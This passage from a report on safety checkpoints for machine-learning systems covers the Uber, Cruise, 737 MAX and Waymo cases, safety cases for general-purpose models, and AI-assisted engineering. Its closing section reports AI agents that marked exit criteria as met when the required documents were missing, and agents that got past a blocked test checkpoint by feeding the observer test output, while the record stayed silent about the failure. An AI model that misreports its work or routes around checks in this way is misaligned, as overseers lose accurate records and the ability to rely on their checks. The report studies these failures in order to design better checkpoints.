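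Neither study can show that requiring a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways. The data include only devices that passed the FDA's checkpoint, so nobody can use them to estimate how many bad devices the checkpoint kept out. Recall figures also leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

The data do support the narrower conclusion that clearance lets through some faults that ordinary use exposes within a year. Lee and colleagues suggest prospective testing before clearance, or clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The second idea would make the first year of use a checkpoint. If the FDA introduced it for some specialties before others, researchers would get something close to the missing controlled comparison.

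### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

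The checkpoint after hazard analysis was the first that should have caught this. People cross roads away from crossings every day, and a reviewer with no knowledge of neural networks could have asked how the car would respond to them.

The next opportunity came when engineers put the driving system into the car. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without replacing everything they did. According to draft NTSB testimony to the Senate, this removed a layer of protection. That left the operator in the driving seat as the last protection. She was looking at her phone, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against the complacency that sets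 in when automation usually works. If a safety argument relies on a person watching the road, the checkpoint before road testing should require evidence that operators do watch it. Uber could have got this evidence from the cameras inside its cars, but its managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

There were also warnings during road testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, and another driver hitting a test car from behind is little evidence of whether the car can detect pedestrians. But nobody outside Uber could assess the incidents, because Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing on its roads. The NTSB later told the federal road safety agency that such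 testing needed risk management requirements.

The Tempe crash is therefore mostly a case of missing checkpoints. It offers some evidence that checkpoints are worth having, though nobody can know whether Uber's managers would have stopped the tests if a reviewer had asked the right questions.

### The Cruise collision and its inquiry

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise describes the second impact as unavoidable, but the car then misclassified it as a side collision and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

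Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here it caused much of the harm. The team should have asked during hazard analysis what happens if someone is under the car, and tested this during system validation by staging collisions with dummies. A criterion based on the number of collisions would not have revealed the problem, because there is one collision whether the car stays put or drives on.

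Cruise also made the regulators' job harder. In meetings with officials, it played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, which interviewed 88 employees and reviewed 200,000 documents (SFist, 2024). The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things.

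The inquiry found that Cruise at first believed it had shown California's regulators the relevant footage (Fortune, 2024), which makes it less clear that this was a cover-up. Luu, who read five news stories about the inquiry's report and then skimmed the report itself, suspects that the writers of four of them had not read it. Cruise paid for the inquiry, which is a reason for caution about its findings on motives. Whatever the motives were, officials depended on the company for the evidence they needed to decide whether the cars could stay on the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the collision. Direct access to the car's recordings would have let officials decide sooner.

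### The 737 MAX

Uber and Cruise were new companies with little outside control, but Boeing's 737 MAX passed a certification process that engineers had refined over decades. The function that failed, called MCAS, was conventional software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

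Early in the project, Boeing's engineers rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The rating meant that Boeing could skip a more rigorous analysis and rely on one sensor. In a 2019 report on these assumptions, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a failed sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that the same failure set off in the real cockpits.

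After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let each activation move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A project should revisit its hazard analysis after a change of this size, but Boeing decided that the rating still held. Some of the FAA officials who had dealt with the weaker version did not know how much Boeing had expanded it.

The FAA had one more checkpoint after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. In December 2018, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, according to a September 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

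Airline travel under this system is extremely safe, so the crashes don't show that certification is worthless. But they are more worrying for anyone who hopes to extend it to learned components. The process failed on a short piece of deterministic code that engineers could trace line by line, because an assumption about people was wrong and a late change did not prompt reviewers to revisit it. Retraining a network is also a late change, and its effects are much harder for reviewers to see.

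### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published more about its checkpoint than its competitors did before their accidents. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before releasing a new version of its driving system.

Some criteria concern driving. For one of these, Waymo stages conflicts caused by other road users and compares the system with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger. Others cover predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Several criteria concern the development work, such as whether engineers have finished the safety analyses and dealt with every bug in scope.

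Each method has an owner who writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior staff uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation begins. Separate staff challenge the reasoning in the company's safety case.

The board can restrict a release instead of accepting or refusing it outright. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in one city than in another, or release the version to a few cars first. Restrictions are useful when the evidence is good but incomplete. They also make refusal less likely, because everybody can nearly always agree to some smaller release.

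Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion formally outranks the others and that the board weighs them together qualitatively. They leave out all the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. An outsider therefore can't check whether any particular release met the targets. Everyone in the chain, including those who challenge the safety case, works for Waymo. They report that a single event has blocked a whole deployment, which is direct evidence that the checkpoint sometimes stops a release, but they don't describe the event or say how many releases have been refused.

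### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had been in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over that distance. Allowing for chance, the underlying number could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

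For injuries of any severity, the reduction is 82%. This figure relies on an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious-injury comparison uses no correction.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it bases the crash counts on reports that federal law requires it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. The comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance. Within those limits, this is strong evidence that the cars crash much less often than human drivers do. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the release process, because Waymo also has good sensors, a great deal of data and years of practice, and nobody has run the same fleet without a Safety Board.

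### Two faults that came back

American carmakers file a recall for a safety defect even when the fix is a software update. Unlike its crash figures, Waymo's recalls test the checkpoint at which a company decides that a repair has worked.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo cars that sometimes stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, then set off again while the lights were still on (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to a recall in December but said its recent software fixes were enough and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents with school buses in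 Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January 2026.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency's reason was that most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The fix was therefore incomplete, though this does not prove that the rate of incidents went up, since Waymo was growing and more people were watching for them.

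The second fault involved closed roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had already driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

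California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" that had persisted despite corrective actions. Waymo also stopped its freeway service elsewhere. The California halt was its second there in a year, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed lanes, and again over a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Its cars will stay off freeways until it has a better remedy for the closed lanes.

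Both faults are consistent with the crash figures. The cars can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle a row of traffic cones incorrectly, and crash statistics exclude incidents without a collision. But traffic rules are one of Waymo's twelve criteria, so its checkpoint should have caught both faults. Either the targets were too loose or the predictions of how the cars would behave were wrong. Outsiders cannot tell which because Waymo does not publish the targets.

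The California order is the clearest case here of an outside checkpoint limiting a system before it caused the kind of injury officials feared. The department could restrict the permits and remove a specific condition from the ODD, so it had an option between closing the whole service and doing nothing.

### What practitioners report

Accident reports describe a few companies in unusual detail. Interviews cover more ordinary projects, but the published samples are small. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who build machine learning for critical uses in cars and telecommunications. They identified 17 difficulties with specifying training data and runtime monitors, and sorted them into six groups. If a team cannot say what its data should contain, reviewers at the checkpoint after the data phase have no firm standard to check the data against.

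For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about two established hazard-analysis methods. The interviews suggested that the methods could usefully structure risk assessment but would be hard to fit into fast-paced machine-learning work. The questions were about social and ethical risks in general, so the answers may not apply to train or aircraft makers. Neither study measured whether a review had ever stopped a product.

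### Why checkpoints fail

Schedule pressure rarely involves an order to ignore a danger. Managers face certain, immediate losses if they stop, while the harm from going ahead may never happen. The House committee found that competition with Airbus pushed Boeing to keep the MAX on schedule and avoid expensive new pilot training. Any finding that MCAS needed such training would have threatened the aircraft's main selling point. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that similar pressure affects medical devices, because the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded manufacturers, whose investors may want early launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more units in use, so more people can notice a fault.

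Reviewers can lack independence even when they formally represent the regulator. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Reviewers can also lack expertise. According to the NTSB's draft testimony on the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management, so even a sincere internal review there might not have found much.

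Late changes to criteria are harder to document, because a company that relaxes a threshold after a bad result has little reason to publish the fact. Waymo's procedure offers some protection, because new criteria usually start as informative and count towards a release only later, if senior staff from several departments agree. This would make it difficult for a team to replace a test its model is failing with an easier one mid-review. A related problem arose with MCAS, where the criterion stayed the same but the design changed and no longer matched it. A checkpoint record should therefore state which version of the design the evidence describes, and reviewers should compare it with the version under review.

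People most easily accept a document in place of evidence when it records a completed action. Waymo's filing on the school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), states that every affected car had received the updated software. That would be a reasonable basis for closing a recall for a faulty airbag, because fitting a good part removes the defect. But a learned component still needs testing after the update is installed, so the recall should have stayed open until the cars had met a stated number of school buses, under observation, without passing one illegally.

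## General-purpose models in safety-critical applications

The checkpoints for data and training assume that the company seeking approval trained the model or can get the records from whoever did. This assumption fails for general-purpose models, such as large language models and vision-language models, which also take images. A supplier trains the model for no particular use, on data it mostly does not disclose, and often before anyone has thought of the product. The integrator, the company that builds the product around the model, joins the lifecycle after most of the data and training work is done.

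### What the integrator lacks in each phase

| Phase | What the integrator lacks | Possible substitute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Knowledge of everything the model can do | The integrator's own hazard analysis, including unexpected instructions | Behaviour that nobody has discovered yet |
| Safety requirements and ODD | A model trained to meet these requirements | A narrow ODD and a short list of permitted outputs | Free text, which no ODD can list in full |
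| Data | Data requirements, sources and label checks | Supplier documents; the integrator's own data for further training | Gaps and errors in the original data |
| Training | Design records and a repeatable training process | Records of the further training | Whatever the model learned before |
| Model verification | Proof that the model has never seen the test data | Newly recorded tests across the ODD | Rare failures |
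| Integration and system validation | Control of timing and hardware, if the supplier hosts the model | A downloaded copy on the integrator's computer; a runtime monitor | Hazards that no monitor can check |
| Operation, change and retirement | Control of updates | A pinned version, notice of changes and a way back | The supplier may withdraw the version |

The gap is widest in the data and training phases. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects applicants to document every step from raw data to the delivered model, so that auditors can trace a fault to its cause. They also describe an early FAA trial with a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described its datasets, how it had collected them and how it had trained the network, and the FAA agreed with Collins on a way to show compliance. The network was only at DAL D, and a pilot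 could ignore its advice. An integrator who bought a model from another company could not supply the same description.

Suppliers usually disclose the type of architecture, the number of parameters and broad categories of training data, but withhold detailed lists of sources, according to a guide for integrators by Standard Intelligence. The EU AI Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation, including the type and origin of the training data. This information helps integrators choose a supplier but does little to support a safety argument, because a category such as "images from the web" doesn't show how many images include people kneeling beside a railway at night.

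Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, restores part of the normal process. Suppose the depot's freight company downloaded a vision-language model and fine-tuned it on data from its own encounters with people on the track. The company could apply its usual criteria to that dataset, such as a minimum count for every combination of conditions, and record each design choice. But the model would start from the supplier's weights. If its original training had led it to confuse crouching people with equipment, the new examples might correct this in dry weather but not in rain.

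Restricting a model's outputs is useful when every permitted output is safe, for example when a model proposes a speed and a conventional monitor caps it. It helps much less with perception. The company could force the model to answer only "person" or "clear", which would prevent malformed answers, but the model could still answer "clear" when someone is on the track.

### Testing without the training records

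The rule of three applies to any component, whoever built it, so a purchased model at the depot would need the same 150,000 failure-free encounters as the company's own network.

Missing records matter more when an assessor wants to give credit for careful development. In the earlier Bayesian example, lowering the assessor's prior confidence from 90% to 50% added about 122,500 encounters to the test. If missing records caused that drop, the company would need roughly another year of staged tests at one a minute.

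The testers also have to record their own images, because any public image may have been in the original training data. If the supplier hosts the model, every test sends those images to the supplier, so the contract should forbid training on them.

All these counts apply to a single version. The company can keep that version for as long as it likes if it has downloaded the weights, but access to a hosted version depends on the supplier's policy. Standard Intelligence advises integrators to ask about notice of changes, withdrawal of old versions and the option to roll back. A fixed version name may not be enough, since the supplier could still change the servers or the filters around the model. The company would also need to hear about a withdrawal early enough to repeat its tests. At the depot, repeating them takes over a year, and a supplier may release several new models in that time.

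### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

SimLingo is a research driving system based on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and plain-language instructions and produces driving actions with a verbal explanation. A passenger could tell such a car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing safety-case methods for self-driving cars do not address this kind of hazard.

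The safety analysis of SimLingo starts with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use. It lists five of SimLingo's functions, such as processing camera information and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each situation, it considers what happens if a function fails and rates the risk. It then adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction.

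The analysis produces two reusable arguments in safety-case notation, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions in each situation and one that it accepts safe ones. A developer needs both, because a car could satisfy the first by refusing every instruction or the second by obeying every one.

The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context is the CARLA simulator, with one camera as the only sensor and other road users behaving randomly. The method draws its evidence from the system's existing documents and outputs. Even complete evidence of this kind would support a claim only about simulated roads.

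The simulator also influences the argument, because Yu and colleagues reason that the car should accept safe instructions partly to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. They give safe events no risk rating, but refusing a safe instruction on a real road can be dangerous, for example if the passenger shouts "stop" because a child has run behind the car.

Yu and colleagues leave several safety objectives for future work, including handling ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between what the camera shows and what the passenger says, and uncertainty. Ambiguity may be the hardest of these to test. To show that the car obeys at most one dangerous instruction in 1,000, testers would need to give it 3,000 independent dangerous instructions and see no errors. Rewordings of a single instruction, such as "reverse now", would not count as independent.

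### A general method for AI safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for building safety cases for any AI system. It gives three reasons why conventional safety cases fit these systems badly: developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, there is often no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model in ways the system owner can't control.

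Their method sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and supplies templates for combining them. For example, a developer might claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability and support this with tests and expert judgement. Four patterns cover recurring problems, such as keeping a safety case valid through updates and judging risk when nobody knows the right answer.

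For the last problem, developers can argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that the people or systems used as a baseline have often never been formally certified. The depot has the same difficulty, because nobody has measured how many people its drivers fail to notice. Showing that they miss no more than one in 50,000 would take as large a test as the one required for the model.

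The method's case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. If the system made a mistake, a bidder could lose a contract, but normally no one would be injured. The case study illustrates how to organise an argument, but does not establish whether the templates could support a claim that the rate of fatal failures is low.

### What an integrator can inherit from the supplier

The largest suppliers have their own phased risk management. They test models during and after training, compare the results with thresholds in a published framework, decide which safeguards to add, and monitor use after release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers abilities that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical"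 also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

These checkpoints concern different hazards. A model could pass all of them and still be poor at detecting people in the rain, because the supplier has no reason to test it at a railway depot.

The supplier's evidence may also be weaker than its conclusion suggests. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme found unjustified steps and unresolved doubts. An integrator who read only the conclusion would have missed these problems.

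Even a sound argument that relies on a model's limited ability applies only to that model. It gets weaker with each more capable model, so the integrator could not reuse it after an upgrade.

Lee and colleagues propose a registry in which authorities store verified safety cases and track changes to them. This could save integrators from examining the same model separately. Each integrator would still have to supply the part of the argument about its own operational design domain.

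### How far the standards have gone

EASA's 2024 concept paper classed large language models as "hybrid AI", which combines approaches such as machine learning and explicit knowledge, and left them for later issues of the paper. The first proposed regulation, from November 2025, also excludes them. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend its framework to generative AI at a later date.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the new issue may go further by covering large language models and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning and symbolic AI but not generative AI. In September the agency still grouped language models with the emerging technologies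 it planned to discuss in Cologne. Applicants can therefore expect some route for low-criticality uses but have no settled list of evidence to prepare.

The ISO groups offer less guidance specific to these models. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover particular methods in detail, so a carmaker has to work out for itself how the requirements apply to a language model. ISO/IEC's classes and usage levels can already accommodate a language model. It would probably fall into the class that engineers cannot develop and review with existing techniques. The easiest use to justify would then be level D, where the model is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The technical specification meant to turn this scheme into requirements is still a draft.

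### When AI does the engineering work

A general-purpose model can also affect safety without being installed in the product, because engineers can use it to write requirements, code, tests or parts of a safety case. Ryan reports that one finalist in a competition at EASA's Cologne event helps engineers with certification and compliance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work in the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027.

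Aviation companies already use a process called tool qualification to show that a software tool is reliable enough for the work it does. The standard, DO-330, has five levels. The strictest applies to a tool that writes DAL A code that nobody verifies, and the mildest usually applies to a tool that could only fail to detect an error. The stricter levels require evidence about how the developer built the tool, so a company that tried to qualify a language model at those levels would again lack the supplier's records.

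EASA's rule of thumb is that a tool may not need qualification if engineers fully and independently verify its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Under this rule, an AI-written program could enter an aircraft project through the same reviews and tests as a human-written one.

Some AI outputs are easier to check fully than others. Reviewers can compare code with its requirements line by line, but they have no higher-level document to show what is missing from a list of hazards. If a model left out the fitters working beside the track, every entry in its list could still be correct. AI-written safety arguments have a similar problem, because a reviewer can check every cited report and still overlook a hazard that the argument never mentions.

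Tests may not be an independent check on code when the same AI tool writes both, because both can contain the same mistake. Suppose a tool writes a locomotive's braking code and its tests. The requirement is to detect people at least 25 metres ahead, and the code measures this distance from the camera, which sits two metres behind the front buffers. A person 25 metres from the camera is only 23 metres from the buffers, but the locomotive needs 24 metres to stop. The tests also measure from the camera, so the code passes.

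Using a second model as the reviewer may not solve this. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was high among larger and more accurate models, even those from different suppliers. Human reviewers have weaknesses too. In another study Tan cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

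### An AI-written design behind a fixed check

Tan's own study, from October 2026, uses a different arrangement: AI produces an artefact, and a deterministic program accepts or rejects it. The task was to analyse the strength of a spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Tan divided the work into 17 units and decided beforehand how AI could be used in each. Conventional tools did the calculations, and a person made the judgements, sometimes with advice from AI.

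In one unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry. The model had no access to the checking program or an engineer's reference design. The checking program ran the model's code, measured the resulting shape and applied 23 checks to features such as hole positions and overall size. Tan had tested the checking program beforehand on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. The model was allowed three attempts before an engineer would take over, but its first design passed.

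Tan points out that one success is little evidence of how often the model would succeed. The arrangement relies on the checker, and even a checker that applies its rules perfectly will miss any engineering requirement the rules omit. A person therefore had to judge separately whether the shape suited the analysis.

The later stress calculation exposed such an omission. Engineers simulate a part by dividing it into small elements, and they trust the result only if it changes little as the elements get smaller. With smaller elements, the highest relevant stress in the spar rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals. The change was 25.9% of the new value, against an allowed 5%, so the program did not record a pass and referred the question to a person. It did so even though the spar seemed strong enough on the new figure alone, which was about half the 469 megapascals at which the metal starts to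 deform permanently.

The rule had excluded the area around the spar's clamped end, where Tan expected a misleading peak, but the peak appeared at the opposite end, where the simulated load was attached. A later check showed that stress in the middle of that part of the spar hardly changed between the two simulations. Tan still kept the original verdict and left any change to the rule for a future run. A team under schedule pressure might have extended the excluded area and recorded a pass.

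This was a single run by the method's designer, who did not claim that the spar was safe or certifiable. The method is a good model for artefacts that a program can measure, such as a shape or a file format, but few requirements or safety arguments can be measured this way.

### Checkpoints that agents satisfied on paper

AI agents that carry out a whole project also have to pass its checkpoints. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes an eight-phase method for building software with agents, in which a program outside the model controls each transition between phases. The agent can request a move to the next phase but cannot approve it.

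In the early versions, the agent itself marked the exit criteria as met. One phase required a document showing which kinds of flaw the agent had looked for in each module. In the projects that Moreira recovered, this document was almost entirely absent, although the agent had marked the criterion as met throughout. The controlling program required only that the criterion be marked as met.

Moreira introduced two stricter kinds of criterion. For some documents, the program now blocks the transition until a file exists with more than trivial content. For tests, the agent's own report is no longer enough, and a separate process must have observed a successful run. Neither change can establish that a document is good.

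The stricter test criterion then blocked sound work in four of 12 small projects, because the observing process had failed to record that the tests had passed. The agents got past the checkpoint by giving that process the output of a real test run, and they disclosed this. The process would also have accepted invented output. In all four projects, the record of exit criteria correctly stated that the tests had passed but did not mention the checkpoint's failure, so an auditor who read only that record would have concluded that the checkpoint had worked in all 12 projects.

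Genuine test results could also be misleading. In one project, 62 tests passed even though one of the software's safeguards checked a condition that could never be false. The agent found this through mutation testing, deliberately breaking the code to see whether any tests would fail.

Moreira both designed and evaluated the method, and had no comparison projects, so the study cannot show whether the method improves software. It does document two ways a checkpoint can fail. Teams should test a checkpoint on work they know is good as well as on deliberately bad work, because people and agents who have learned to bypass a faulty checkpoint can also bypass it when it is right.
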